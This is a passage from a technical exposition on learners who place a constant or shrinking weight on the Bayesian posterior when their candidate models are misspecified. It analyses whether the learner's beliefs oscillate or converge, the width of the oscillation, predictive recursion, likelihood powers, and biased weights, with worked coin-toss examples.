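The updating factor for the middle candidate is the same average of the other two factors. Because the logarithm is strictly concave, the log belief in 0.5 minus the same average of the log beliefs in 0.3 and 0.8 rises by at least some fixed amount after every toss, heads or tails, and so grows without limit. Since the log belief in 0.5 cannot exceed zero, the beliefs in 0.3 and 0.8 cannot both stay away from zero. If γ is below the threshold for the pair 0.5 and 0.8, which is about 0.65, the belief in 0.8 recovers whenever it becomes small, so the belief in 0.3 disappears. In general, only the nearest candidate on each side of the truth can survive.

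With a fair coin and candidates at 1/4, 1/3 and 3/4, the pull towards the closest mixture alone is consistent with any belief in the first candidate from 0 to 1/2. The result above also shows that this belief tends to zero under a constant weight.

At γ = 0.01, the simulations of Kets and colleagues were too short to contradict this, although all three gamblers still had some wealth after 100,000 rounds. When the forecast is near 0.6, the quantity above rises by about 0.0000125 per round, or 1.25 over the whole run. If the gamblers start with equal wealth, the one at 0.3 still holds roughly 8 per cent of it at the end. After that, this share halves about every 33,000 rounds. At γ = 0.1, the process is about a hundred times faster, and in the simulations the gambler at 0.3 vanished quickly as the weight increased.

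Bottazzi and Giachini argue informally that every candidate survives if the weight γ is small enough, however many candidates there are. Their argument keeps only the part of the growth rate proportional to γ. But over the long run, that part averages to nearly zero for candidates near the middle and near the edges alike, and the much smaller part proportional to γ² determines which survive.

With three or more possible observations, more than two candidates can survive. Bervoets and colleagues' proof for small weights uses a principle from models of competing species. In a lasting long-run pattern, every surviving candidate has an average growth rate of zero. To find out whether a missing candidate would come back, we need to average its growth rate over all the beliefs that the survivors pass through, weighted by the time spent at each.

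In their example, three observations are equally likely, and each of the three candidates gives a different one probability 1/5 and the other two 2/5. When the learner is nearly certain of one candidate, belief in a rival grows on average if (1 + γ)(1 − γ/2) is above 1. This is true at every weight γ below 1, so the learner never settles on a single candidate. Suppose instead that two candidates share almost all the belief. If γ is below about 0.646, the small belief in the third grows on average however the other two divide the rest, so all three survive. At larger weights, belief in the third grows when one of the other two is close to certainty but shrinks when they are evenly balanced. Whether the third survives then depends on how beliefs in the other two move over time.

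## How far and how fast beliefs oscillate

When the weight is below the threshold, the beliefs never settle, but the share of time they spend in each region converges. In the coin example, the long-run share of tosses after which the belief in A lies between 0.8 and 0.9 is a little over 40 per cent with γ = 0.1 and about 90 per cent with γ = 0.01. For small weights, a short formula gives the width of the oscillation.

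### Shares of time

The next belief depends only on the current belief and the next toss, so the beliefs form a *Markov chain*, a random sequence in which the past affects the future only through the present value. With γ = 0.1, for example, a belief of 5/6 moves to 0.844 with probability 2/3 and to 0.8125 with probability 1/3.

Bervoets and colleagues simulate the coin example and plot the forecasts under a constant weight, a shrinking weight and Bayes' rule. The forecast under the constant weight keeps oscillating around 2/3. They don't state the weight they used, so we can't read from the plot how wide the oscillation is for a given γ.

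Bervoets and colleagues describe such a path by its *occupation measure*, the share of tosses so far after which the belief lay in each region. If the belief in A was above 0.9 after 300 of the first 1,000 tosses, the occupation measure of that region is 0.3. A distribution is *invariant* if, when we draw the current belief at random from it, the belief after one more toss has the same distribution. They prove that any distribution the occupation measures approach in the long run is invariant.

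This doesn't identify the distribution, because several are invariant. Certainty in A is invariant, and so is certainty in B. Below the threshold, another invariant distribution describes the oscillation. Any lottery between these is invariant too, such as tossing a coin once to decide between certainty in A and certainty in B.

With two candidates, only one invariant distribution gives both of them positive belief, and the starting belief has no effect on the long-run shares. To see why, suppose that two learners with the same weight watch the same tosses, one starting from a belief of 0.5 in A and the other from 0.9. Their log odds differ by 2.197. With γ = 0.1, the gap is 2.171 if the first toss lands heads and 2.141 if it lands tails. In general, observation x multiplies a small gap in log odds by

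1 + γ(1 − γ) × [1 − pA(x)/m(x)] × [1 − pB(x)/m(x)] / { [1 − γ + γpA(x)/m(x)] × [1 − γ + γpB(x)/m(x)] }

The forecast m(x) always lies between pA(x) and pB(x), so exactly one of the first two brackets is negative and the factor is below 1. Below the threshold, the beliefs keep returning to the middle, where the gap shrinks noticeably each time, so the two learners end up with the same beliefs, whereas two Bayesians would keep a gap of 2.197 forever.

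We still need to know that the beliefs don't spend nearly all their time close to certainty. Benaïm and Schreiber (2018), in *Persistence and extinction for stochastic ecological models with internal and external variables*, study competing species whose population sizes are multiplied each period by a random factor that depends on the whole community. The constant-weight rule has this form, with beliefs in place of population sizes. For two species, they prove that if each one grows on average when it is rare, the long-run share of time in which either is below a small level η is at most a × η^s, for some positive a and s. This holds at a fixed weight, unlike results about vanishing weights. Very low levels still occur, but infrequently.

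In the coin example we can calculate how infrequent. A standard result for random walks, applied to the factors by which heads and tails multiply a small belief in B, says that the share of time below η shrinks like η^s, where s solves

2/3 × (1 − 2γ/3)^(−s) + 1/3 × (1 + 2γ)^(−s) = 1

The solution is about 2.3 for γ = 0.1, 0.68 for γ = 0.2 and 0.15 for γ = 0.3. With γ = 0.1, halving η cuts the share of time by a factor of nearly five. With γ = 0.3, halving η cuts the share by only about a tenth, so the learner spends a lot of time extremely close to certainty in A.

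Benaïm and Schreiber also show that the probability that a rare species has not recovered falls at least geometrically with time. With γ = 0.1, belief in B typically takes about 160 tosses to rise from 0.001 to 0.01.

### What happens as the weight shrinks to zero

Theorem 3 of Bervoets and colleagues covers any finite set of candidates. It concerns a sequence of weights that falls to zero and, for each weight, a distribution that the occupation measures approach along at least one sequence of times. If these distributions converge as the weights fall, their limit gives probability one to the beliefs that produce the closest mixture. The share of time that the beliefs spend within any fixed tolerance of the closest mixture therefore tends to 1 as the weight tends to zero.

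The proof adapts ideas from Benaïm and Schreiber. It starts from the weighted log belief that failed to repair the convergence proof, which in the coin example is 5/6 × log(belief in A) + 1/6 × log(belief in B). Let G be the expected change in this quantity over one toss, given the current belief.

The long-run average of G cannot be positive. Otherwise the weighted log belief would grow without limit, but it can never exceed zero.

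For small weights, however, G is positive except close to the closest mixture. Write c(x) for the probability that the closest mixture gives to x. Then

G ≈ γ × [ sum over x of p*(x) × c(x)/m(x) − 1 ] ≥ γ × [ D(p* ‖ m) − D(p* ‖ c) ]

The inequality holds because t − 1 is at least log t. The right-hand side is positive unless the forecast m is the closest mixture. If the beliefs spent much of their time far from the closest mixture, the large positive values of G there would outweigh the small negative values near it, making the average positive. So the share of time spent far away must be small, and it shrinks to zero as the weight does.

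The theorem gives no figure for how small the weight has to be, but the same argument gives a bound in any particular case. With γ = 0.1, G is at least 0.0099 whenever the belief in A is 0.5 or less, and it is never below about −0.0008. The average of G cannot be positive, so the belief in A can be 0.5 or less at most about 7 per cent of the time. With γ = 0.01, the limit is about 0.7 per cent. The true shares are far smaller, because the argument uses only the sign of an average.

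Theorem 3 also does not determine the beliefs when more than one set of them produces the closest mixture. For the fair coin with candidates at 1/4, 1/3 and 3/4, it allows any belief in the first candidate from 0 to 1/2. That belief goes to 0 under every small constant weight, so the limiting beliefs are 0, 3/5 and 2/5.

*Market selection and learning under model misspecification* (Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani, 2023) studies the same rule in financial markets and proves a bound for a fixed weight. Suppose the true distribution is a mixture of the candidates, and each candidate gives every observation a probability above some ε. Then the long-run average KL divergence of the forecast is at most γ / [2(1 − γ + ε)²]. In the coin example, this bound is about ten times too large.

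### The width of the oscillation

To get the actual width, we can look at beliefs close to the closest mixture, where the pull is nearly proportional to the distance. Suppose there are two candidates and the closest mixture puts weight q on A, with q strictly between 0 and 1. Define

κ = q(1 − q) × sum over x of p*(x) × [ pA(x) − pB(x) ]² / c(x)²

When the belief in A differs from q by a small amount d, the expected change over one step is about −γκd. The noise in each step has a variance of about γ²κq(1 − q). Now let v be the variance of the belief around q in the long run. Each step removes about 2γκv of it through the pull and adds γ²κq(1 − q) through the noise. These balance when

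v = γq(1 − q)/2

The factor κ measures how informative the observations are. More informative observations strengthen both the pull and the noise, so κ cancels and affects only the speed. A deviation from q shrinks on average by a fraction γκ per step, so it falls to about 37 per cent (1/e) of its initial size after 1/(γκ) steps.

In the coin example, q is 5/6 and κ is 0.156. The forecast of heads changes by half as much as the belief, so its standard deviation is half the belief's.

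| Weight γ | Standard deviation of belief in A | Standard deviation of forecast | Tosses for a deviation to fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.042 | 64 |
| 0.05 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 128 |
| 0.01 | 0.026 | 0.013 | 640 |
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 6,400 |

A weight 100 times smaller makes the oscillation ten times narrower and 100 times slower. A small weight also slows the start. With γ = 0.01, a learner who begins at 0.5 needs about 1,200 tosses to get within one standard deviation of 5/6.

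If a share q of a population is of type A, the share of type A in a random sample of n items has variance q(1 − q)/n. By the variance formula, the belief varies as much as the share in a sample of 2/γ items. That is 20 items when γ = 0.1 and 200 when γ = 0.01, however many tosses the learner has seen.

The difference between the candidates affects how fast the belief oscillates but not how far. For example, two candidates that give heads probabilities of 0.708 and 0.458 are half as far apart as A and B, but the closest mixture still puts a weight of 5/6 on the first. With γ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the belief is still 0.083, but a deviation takes 256 tosses to fade instead of 64. The forecast varies half as much, because the same change in belief has half the effect on it.

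The derivation requires only that both candidates have an expected likelihood ratio of 1 at the closest mixture, which is true whenever both have positive weight there. It therefore applies even when the true distribution is not a mixture of the candidates. In the earlier example of a match that ends in a win, a loss or a draw, no mixture matches the true distribution. With γ = 0.1, the belief still has a standard deviation of about 0.107 around 9/14, and deviations fade over about 61 matches.

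The formula extends to more than two candidates. If the closest mixture gives every candidate i a positive weight qᵢ, and only one set of beliefs produces that mixture, the variance of the belief in candidate i is γqᵢ(1 − qᵢ)/2. In Bervoets and colleagues' example with three equally likely observations, each belief varies around 1/3 with a standard deviation of about 0.105 when γ = 0.1.

These results are approximations for small weights. The textbooks by Borkar and by Kushner and Yin cover the underlying theory, stochastic approximation with a constant step. As γ shrinks, the deviation divided by √γ behaves more and more like an *Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process*, a continuous random path pulled towards its centre in proportion to its distance from it. In the long run, this process has a normal distribution. With γ = 0.01, the approximation puts the belief in A between 0.78 and 0.89 about 95 per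 cent of the time.

The formula assumes that the observations are independent. If a fair coin instead repeats its last result 80 per cent of the time, the threshold for settling stays the same, but the oscillation is about twice as wide, because a run of heads pushes the belief in the same direction several times. With candidates A and B and γ = 0.01, the standard deviation of the belief rises from about 0.035 to about 0.071.

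### Larger weights

At γ = 0.1 the normal distribution is already only a rough approximation. Two standard deviations above 5/6 is exactly 1, so the upper tail of the normal curve covers impossible beliefs above 1. A better approximation uses the log odds, which have no upper limit. Bottazzi and Giachini (2017), in *Wealth and price distribution by diffusive approximation in a repeated prediction market*, take this approach for the betting market that follows the same equations. They replace the jumps in the log of relative wealth with a continuous random path and report that the resulting distribution is reliable for all acceptable parameter values. They also obtain an explicit formula for the distribution of prices when traders are very risk-averse, which corresponds to a small weight.

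For the coin example with γ = 0.1, the same method gives a lopsided distribution. The belief in A is above 0.95 about 13 per cent of the time and below 0.7 about 3 per cent of the time. Its standard deviation is about 0.08, close to the simple formula's value, but its average is about 0.86 instead of 0.833. The average forecast of heads is therefore about 0.68, slightly too high. The belief spends more time on the high side because the pull weakens as it approaches certainty, so it takes longer to come back from 0.95 than from 0.7.

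This agrees with Bottazzi and Giachini's finding that, in the general market, prices usually do not match the true probabilities even on average. The average price is still closer to the truth than any single trader's opinion, just as 0.68 is closer to 2/3 than 3/4 is. The bias is proportional to the weight, so with γ = 0.01 the average forecast is about 0.668.

Bottazzi and colleagues simulate a similar case, in which the candidates assign probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 to an event whose true probability is 0.6. Their learner puts a weight of 0.35 on the Bayesian posterior, well below the threshold of about 0.85 for these candidates. The learner's forecasts keep fluctuating and tend to stay between 0.6 and 0.8, whereas a Bayesian's quickly settle at 0.8. For this case, the simple formula gives a forecast standard deviation of about 0.10 and a fading time of about 11 observations.

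The simple formula becomes very inaccurate as the weight approaches the threshold, which is 0.349 in the coin example. The next table compares the formula's values with the share of time the learner is almost certain of A, calculated from the log-odds approximation.

| Weight γ | Standard deviation from the simple formula | Share of tosses with a belief in A above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | less than 1% |
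| 0.2 | 0.118 | about 17% |
| 0.3 | 0.144 | about 65% |
| 0.35 or more | does not apply | tends to 100% |

With γ = 0.3, the learner is nearly certain of A about two-thirds of the time, and occasionally a run of tails brings the belief back to the middle. The path looks more like long periods of near-certainty with interruptions than an oscillation around 5/6. As the weight rises to the threshold, the interruptions take up a shrinking share of the time, so the change from oscillating to settling is gradual.

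### Using the oscillation to detect misspecification

Beliefs that don't settle on one candidate are evidence that the set of candidates is misspecified. Bervoets and colleagues therefore propose a test that rejects the set if, after n observations, the beliefs are still more than some distance ε from certainty in every candidate. They leave the choice of n and ε to future research, but the calculations above let us choose them for the coin example.

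The test may wrongly reject a set that contains the true distribution, because the beliefs have not had time to converge, or wrongly accept a misspecified set, because the oscillating beliefs happen to be close to certainty at that moment. We can estimate the probability of the first error by assuming that the coin lands heads with probability 3/4, so that A is true, and the probability of the second by assuming that it lands heads with probability 2/3.

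A learner could start with γ = 0.1 and reject the set if neither belief is above 0.99 after 2,000 tosses. If A is true, the learner wrongly rejects the set roughly 1 or 2 per cent of the time. If the coin lands heads with probability 2/3, the learner wrongly accepts the set less than 1 per cent of the time.

With γ = 0.01, the same cut-off of 0.99 would need something like 200,000 tosses, because the final approach to certainty is slow. But the oscillation is much narrower, so the learner can use a lower cut-off. Rejecting the set if neither belief is above 0.9 after 3,000 tosses keeps both error probabilities at about 1 per cent or less. The distance ε should therefore depend on γ, and the width formula gives a starting point for choosing it. The cut-off needs to be a few standard deviations above the weight that the closest mixture gives to its main candidate.

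With γ = 0.3, checking the belief once usually fails to show that neither model is true. If A is true, a few hundred tosses are enough to take the belief in A above 0.99, but if the coin lands heads with probability 2/3, that belief is still above 0.99 about two-thirds of the time. A long record of beliefs is more useful. If A is true, the belief in B eventually stays small, whereas for the other coin it keeps recovering, though sometimes only after thousands of tosses. When γ is above the threshold, the recoveries stop in both cases, so the misspecification can no longer be detected from the beliefs.

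A small weight does not always reveal that every candidate is false. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.9, for example, the learner becomes certain of A at every weight. Certainty is therefore weak evidence that a candidate is true. It shows only that no mixture of the candidates predicts better than that candidate, or that the weight is too large for the learner to benefit from such a mixture.

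A belief that hovers around a fixed value can still give poor forecasts. In the match example, the belief oscillates steadily around 9/14, and a learner who watches it can conclude that neither candidate is true. But to find out that every mixture of the candidates understates the chance of a draw, the learner has to compare the forecasts with how often each result occurs.

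## Alternatives to a constant weight

Under a constant weight, a learner whose candidates are all false either becomes certain of one of them or keeps oscillating. A learner who gives each new observation less weight than the last can avoid both outcomes, because the forecast then converges to the mixture of candidates closest to the truth. Other changes work less well. Raising the likelihood to a constant power leads to certainty, as Bayes' rule does, and a learner whose weights depend on each observation can become certain of a false candidate even when the true one is among the candidates.

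### Weights that shrink

Write γₙ for the weight at the nth observation. Bervoets and colleagues impose two conditions on these weights:

sum over n of γₙ = ∞

sum over n of exp(−c/γₙ) < ∞ for every c > 0

The first condition ensures that the learner can keep moving as far as it needs to. Weights with a finite sum, such as 1/n², can leave it short of the closest mixture. With a weight of 1/n, the weights remaining after any step still add up to infinity, which, as Martin and Ghosh put it, washes out the effect of the initial guess.

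The second condition makes the noise die out. While the weight is near γ, an unlucky run of tosses can push the belief a noticeable distance from the closest mixture. The probability of this is roughly exp(−c/γ), where c depends on the distance. If these probabilities have a finite sum, this happens only finitely many times. Weights of 1/n, 1/√n and 1/(log n)² satisfy the condition. A weight of 1/log n does not, because exp(−c log n) is n^(−c), and the sum of these terms is infinite when c is 1 or less. Textbooks usually require the squares of the weights to have a finite sum, which is stricter and rules out 1/√n.

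Under these two conditions, Theorem 1 of Bervoets and colleagues applies to any learner who starts with some belief in every candidate. With probability one, the beliefs approach those that produce the closest mixture, so the forecast converges to that mixture. In the coin example, the belief in A tends to 5/6 and the forecast of heads to 2/3. When several sets of beliefs produce the same mixture, as with a fair coin and candidates at 1/4, 1/3 and 3/4, the forecast still converges, but the theorem does not show that the beliefs settle on one of those sets.

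The theorem still holds if the weights are random, as long as each one depends only on earlier observations. It also holds if the learner replaces the Bayesian posterior with a noisy estimate that is right on average. Bervoets and colleagues suggest that a statistician who cannot compute the posterior for a complicated set of models could use simple models instead, provided that mixtures of these come close to the distributions of interest.

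Bervoets and colleagues also apply the theorem to causal models. Suppose that diet affects sleep and both affect health, but every candidate model treats diet and sleep as independent. One candidate might give a good diet and good sleep a probability of 0.9 each, and another might give them 0.1 each. An equal mixture of the two gives a good diet together with good sleep a probability of 0.41, whereas independence with the same averages would give 0.25. Mixing independent distributions can therefore produce a correlation. Only the learner's forecasts become correct, so Bervoets and colleagues go too far when they conclude that it converges to the correct causal model. Its beliefs do not show whether diet affects sleep or sleep affects diet.

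### Why the unstable points make the proof hard

The expected update improves the forecast unless it is zero, so once the noise has died out, the beliefs must approach points where it is zero. These points include the closest mixture, certainty in any one candidate, and often mixtures that leave some candidates out. The hard part of the proof is to show that the beliefs approach the closest mixture and not one of the other points.

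Standard theorems show that a random process leaves an unstable resting point because noise pushes it away. That argument fails here because the noise, like the average change, vanishes at the boundary. When the belief in A is 0.001, heads raises it by only 0.002γ and tails lowers it by less than 0.001γ.

The unstable points can also form a continuous line. In Example 2 of Bervoets and colleagues, three observations have probabilities 3/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and there are four candidates:

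| Candidate | Observation 1 | Observation 2 | Observation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The closest mixture is candidate 1 alone. But the pull is also zero whenever the learner has no belief in candidate 1 and equal beliefs in candidates 2 and 3, whatever its belief in candidate 4. These beliefs form a line and all give the same forecast. Even if the probability of converging to any given point on the line is zero, beliefs might still converge to some point on it, because the line has uncountably many points.

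The proof gets around both problems by tracking the log belief in the missing candidate, candidate 1. Everywhere on the line, the expected likelihood ratio of candidate 1 is 5/3. While the beliefs stay close to the line, the log belief in candidate 1 rises on average by about 2/3 × γₙ per observation, less a correction proportional to γₙ², which becomes negligible as the weights shrink. Because the weights add up to infinity, the expected log belief would grow without limit if the learner stayed near the line forever. A log belief cannot exceed zero, so the learner must leave. The argument does not rely on noise, and it covers the whole line at once because the expected ratio is above 1 everywhere on it. When several candidates are missing, the proof uses a weighted average of their log beliefs.

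### Predictive recursion

Statisticians call the same formula with shrinking weights *predictive recursion*. Michael Newton and colleagues proposed it in 1998 as a fast approximation to a Bayesian estimate of mixture weights. Newton published a convergence proof in 2002 that treated the beliefs as the distribution of a randomly changing label. At each observation, the label either stays the same or, with probability γₙ, takes a new value drawn from the Bayesian posterior. Martin and Ghosh explain that the proof has a gap because Newton's condition on the weights implies that the effect of the label's starting value dies out, but not that the label's distribution converges. Ghosh and Tokdar gave a complete proof in 2006.

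Martin and Ghosh then gave a proof for the case where the set of candidates is finite and the true distribution is a mixture of them. They also tested predictive recursion on 50 simulated data sets of 100 observations each. The nine candidates were normal distributions with means from −4 to 4. When the true mixture used all nine, predictive recursion was slightly more accurate than maximum likelihood or a standard Bayesian estimate, and about 100 times faster. When the true mixture used only two, it was still much faster but considerably less accurate.

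Martin and Ghosh suspect that the method is slow to remove candidates that should get no belief, because no belief ever reaches zero. In the coin example, suppose that A is true and the weight is 1/n. When the learner is nearly certain of A, the expected change in its belief b in B is about −(4/3)b²/n per toss, so b shrinks only like 1/log n. After a million tosses, b is typically still a few per cent. Under Bayes' rule, or under a constant weight of 0.1, it would be almost zero by then.

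Martin and Tokdar (2009) extended the analysis to false models in *Asymptotic properties of predictive recursion*. They allow a continuous range of candidates and prove that the estimated mixture converges to the mixture closest to the true distribution, with a bound on the rate. Their conditions limit how much the candidates can differ. In *Revisiting consistency of a recursive estimator of mixing distributions*, Dixit and Martin (2021) point out that these conditions fail when each candidate is a uniform distribution on an interval starting at zero, because one candidate can rule out an observation that another allows. They prove convergence under weaker conditions, but require weights of a/(n + 1) with a below 2/9.

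Martin returned to finite sets to get a better rate. The table compares the results.

| Proof | Candidates | True distribution | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and Ghosh | Finite set, unique mixture weights | A mixture of the candidates | Infinite sum, squares with a finite sum | Beliefs converge to the true mixture weights |
| Martin and Tokdar | May be a continuous range | Need not be a mixture | Like 1/n^a, with a above 1/2 and at most 1 | Forecast converges to the closest mixture, with a rate |
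| Martin | Finite set, unique mixture weights | Need not be a mixture | Like 1/n^a, with a strictly between 1/2 and 1 | Nearly a 1/√n rate if the closest mixture uses every candidate |
| Dixit and Martin | May be a continuous range | Need not be a mixture | a/(n + 1), with a below 2/9 | Forecast converges to the closest mixture |
| Bervoets and colleagues | Any finite set, finitely many observations | Need not be a mixture | The two conditions above | Beliefs approach those that give the closest mixture, with no rate |

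Bervoets and colleagues prove the most general convergence result for finite sets, because they do not require the mixture weights to be unique. Their treatment of the boundary also supplies a step missing from Martin's proof, which assumes that the closest mixture is the only point where the pull is zero.

### How fast the beliefs converge

With weights like n^(−a), Martin and Tokdar's bound on the excess KL divergence of the forecast shrinks like n^(−(1−a)). The bound requires a to be above 2/3, so the guaranteed rate is no better than about n^(−1/3), as *Semiparametric inference in mixture models with predictive recursion marginal likelihood* (2011) notes. Statisticians often use this as a guide in practice. For instance, *Anytime valid and asymptotically optimal inference driven by predictive recursion* (2023) uses a = 0.67 in its numerical examples. The bound is pessimistic because it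 reflects the worst case, in which the closest mixture lies at the edge of the set, and because it covers the largest divergence from the current time onward.

Martin shows that, for a finite set, the beliefs approach the closest mixture at a rate of n^(−(1 − 1/(2a))). As a approaches 1, this rate gets arbitrarily close to 1/√n, the usual rate for estimating a proportion. Martin concludes that weights should vanish quickly, the opposite of what the earlier bound suggested.

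The theorem does not cover the weight 1/n itself. Martin notes that it could be included if all the eigenvalues of a certain matrix were below −1/2, and leaves open whether they are. In the coin example they are not, because one eigenvalue is −κ, where κ = 0.156 is the speed factor from the calculation of the oscillation. Near the closest mixture, the nth toss removes on average a fraction κ/n of the remaining deviation, so the deviation shrinks like n^(−0.156). Halving it takes about 84 times as many tosses.

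An exponent just below 1 hardly helps. With a = 0.99, the theorem gives a rate close to 1/√n, but the effect of the starting belief falls below 1/√n only after about 10⁸⁷ tosses. Dixit and Martin's weights are even slower for this coin, and halving a deviation would take several hundred million times as many tosses. Their theorem guarantees convergence in difficult problems, but it gives no reason to use such small weights in easy ones.

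The best weight for the coin is 1/(κn), or about 6.4/n, which gives the belief a variance of about 0.89/n. A statistician who knew that the true distribution was a mixture of A and B, and estimated the mixture proportions from the share of heads, would get the same variance. But κ depends on the true distribution, which the learner doesn't know. A weight of 1/√n can be used without knowing κ. It removes the effect of the starting belief quickly whatever κ is, and leaves a standard deviation of about 0.026 after 10,000 tosses and 0.008 after a million.

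### A constant power on the likelihood

Another way to under-react is to weaken the evidence before applying Bayes' rule. Economists associate this approach with David Grether, and statisticians call it generalised Bayes:

new belief in i is proportional to current belief in i × pᵢ(x)^η

The power η lies between 0 and 1, and η = 1 is Bayes' rule.

Each observation adds η × log [ pA(x)/pB(x) ] to the log odds of A against B, whatever the current belief. With η = 0.1, heads adds 0.11 and tails subtracts 0.11. The average change per toss is 0.0366, so by the law of large numbers the log odds grow without limit and the learner becomes certain of A. This takes about ten times as long as it does for a Bayesian, whose average change is ten times as large. In general, a constant power leads to certainty of the closest candidate, as Bayes' rule does.

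Under-reaction alone therefore does not make beliefs oscillate. A power discounts heads and tails equally, so the log odds of A keep rising on average however confident the learner is. Under a small constant weight, they fall on average once the belief in A is high enough. Bervoets and colleagues describe the constant weight as under-reaction on a linear scale and the power as under-reaction on a logarithmic scale.

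They state their result for powers that may change over time, but their inequality compares the largest power with the smallest, so it proves the result only for a constant power. A similar argument covers any powers up to 1 that are fixed in advance and add up to infinity. With a power of 1/n on the nth toss, the belief in A is typically about 0.99 after a million tosses. With 1/n², the log odds never move more than 1.81 from their starting value, so a belief that starts at 0.5 never rises above 0.86.

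Grether's full rule also allows a power on the current belief. If that power is below one, the learner keeps forgetting old evidence, so the beliefs never settle. With a power of 0.9 on the belief and 1 on the likelihood, the log odds of A in the coin example fluctuate around 3.66, which corresponds to a belief of about 0.97 rather than the closest mixture. They would keep fluctuating even if A were true.

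Statisticians use a power on the likelihood for a different purpose. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014; journal version 2017) show what can go wrong when the set of models is very large. Their simplest experiment flips a fair coin for each data point. If it lands heads, x is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 and y is noise around zero, and if it lands tails, both are exactly zero. The learner fits curves of increasing complexity and assumes that the noise has the same size everywhere, so every model is false. The closest model is the simplest, a flat line at zero, and it starts with a substantial share of the belief. But as the data accumulate, the Bayesian posterior moves to more and more complicated curves, which predict badly.

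This happens because the Bayesian forecast averages many curves, and its log-loss is substantially lower than that of even the closest single model. In a small finite set of models, this advantage is temporary because the posterior eventually concentrates, but in this experiment there are always more complicated curves to mix. The low log-loss is of little use to a statistician who wants a good curve, since the forecasts have a large squared error.

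Grünwald and van Ommen use a power below one to bring the posterior back towards the closest single model. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses the power from the data, with a small power when the ordinary posterior is too spread out. In an illustration with 100 data points, it chose about 0.4 and predicted well, while ordinary Bayes did not. When the model was correct, it did about as well as ordinary Bayes. They recommend ordinary Bayes for anyone who cares only about log-loss. A small enough constant weight preserves a mixture of models, whereas a constant power is a way to avoid one, so the two have opposite effects.

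### Weights that depend on the new observation

The convergence proof for a true candidate requires the learner to fix each weight before seeing the observation it applies to. Part (d) of the 2010 theorem by Epstein and colleagues shows that the learner can otherwise converge to a false candidate. Suppose a coin is fair, and the learner considers two values for the probability of heads, the true value of 1/2 and a false value of 1/4. The learner follows Bayes' rule after tails but puts less weight on the Bayesian posterior after heads. The learner then converges to the false value with positive probability if and only if the weight after heads is below 0.5.

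With a weight of 0.4 after heads, the learner converges to certainty in the false candidate with probability one. When the learner is almost certain of the false candidate, heads multiplies its small belief in the true one by 1.4 and tails multiplies it by 0.67. One of each multiplies that belief by 0.93, so it shrinks. When the learner is almost certain of the true candidate, heads multiplies its small belief in the false one by 0.8 and tails multiplies it by 1.5. One of each multiplies that belief by 1.2, so it grows. Only certainty in the false candidate is therefore stable.

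Bervoets and colleagues consider a weight of γₙ × α(x), where γₙ shrinks and α(x) depends only on the observation. The learner then behaves as if it used ordinary shrinking weights on observations from a distorted source, where each observation has probability proportional to p*(x) × α(x). The forecast converges to the mixture closest to this distorted source. In the fair-coin example, setting α to 0.4 for heads and 1 for tails gives a distorted coin that lands heads with probability 2/7, close to the false value of 1/4.

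A distorted source may still lead to better forecasts than Bayes' rule. In the original coin example, let α be 2/3 for heads and 1/2 for tails. The forecast then converges to the distorted probability of heads, 8/11 or about 0.727. This is closer to the true 2/3 than A's 3/4, to which a Bayesian's forecast converges. If α is 3/4 for heads and 1/4 for tails, the distorted probability is 6/7. No mixture of A and B gives a probability that high, so the learner becomes certain of A.

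People with confirmation bias react more strongly to evidence that supports their current opinion, so their weights also depend on their beliefs. Bervoets and colleagues model this by setting α to 3/4 for a toss that supports the candidate the learner favours and 1/4 for one that contradicts it. A learner who favours A in effect sees a coin that lands heads with probability 6/7, and is pulled towards certainty in A. A learner who favours B in effect sees a coin that lands heads with probability 0.4, and is pulled towards a belief of 0.3 in A, where the forecast of heads is exactly 0.4. Beliefs of 0.3 and 1 in A are both stable, so the starting belief or chance in the early tosses can determine which one the learner approaches.

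Bervoets and colleagues present these examples as evidence that non-Bayesian updating can still do better than Bayes' rule. At a belief of 0.3, however, the learner's forecast is much worse than that of a Bayesian who is certain of A, with a KL divergence of 0.145 compared with 0.017.

The opposite bias can stop beliefs from settling. In another example from the same paper, the coin still lands heads with probability 2/3, but the candidates give heads 9/10 and 1/10. The learner applies Bayes' rule in full when a toss contradicts the current opinion, and uses a weight of 1/n when it agrees. Once 1/n is tiny, tosses that agree barely change the belief. A belief of 0.75 in the first candidate falls to 0.25 after tails and returns to 0.75 at the next head, and these swings continue forever.

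The same would happen if heads had probability 9/10, making the first candidate true. A tail would still reduce the odds by a factor of nine, and later heads would restore no more than that. Epstein and colleagues had conjectured that beliefs might fail to converge in some cases of this kind.

### Weights above one

A learner with γ above 1 moves past the Bayesian posterior. Epstein and colleagues show in part (b) of their theorem that forecasts still become accurate with positive probability if one candidate is true and the learner fixes each weight in advance. The expected belief in the true candidate never falls, so that belief is not certain to vanish, though large steps can sometimes drive it to zero.

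Part (c) gives an example. The coin is fair, the candidates for its probability of heads are 1/2 and some smaller value b, and the learner uses a constant weight γ above 2. The weight also has an upper limit, which depends on b, because beliefs must not become negative. Suppose b = 0.4 and γ = 3. When the learner is nearly certain of the false candidate, heads multiplies the belief in the truth by 1.75 and tails multiplies it by 0.5. A head and a tail together multiply it by 0.875, so the learner can settle on the false candidate. When the learner is nearly certain of the truth, heads multiplies the belief in the false candidate by 0.4 and tails multiplies it by 1.6. Together they multiply it by 0.64, so the learner can also settle on the truth, depending on the early tosses.

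The published paper claimed that beliefs end up at the false candidate with probability at least one half. After Kim-Sau Chung questioned the proof, Epstein and colleagues issued a corrigendum. The original proof assumed that the size of the random part of each step depends only on the date, but it also depends on the history. The corrected proof shows only that the probability is positive.

Epstein and colleagues also conjecture that, in general, only severe over-reaction can keep a learner from reaching the truth. In this example, the line between mild and severe over-reaction is γ = 2. When the learner is nearly certain of b, the belief in the truth shrinks if and only if γ is above 2, whatever b is. When γ is between 1 and 2, certainty in the truth is the only stable outcome, so the learner reaches it.

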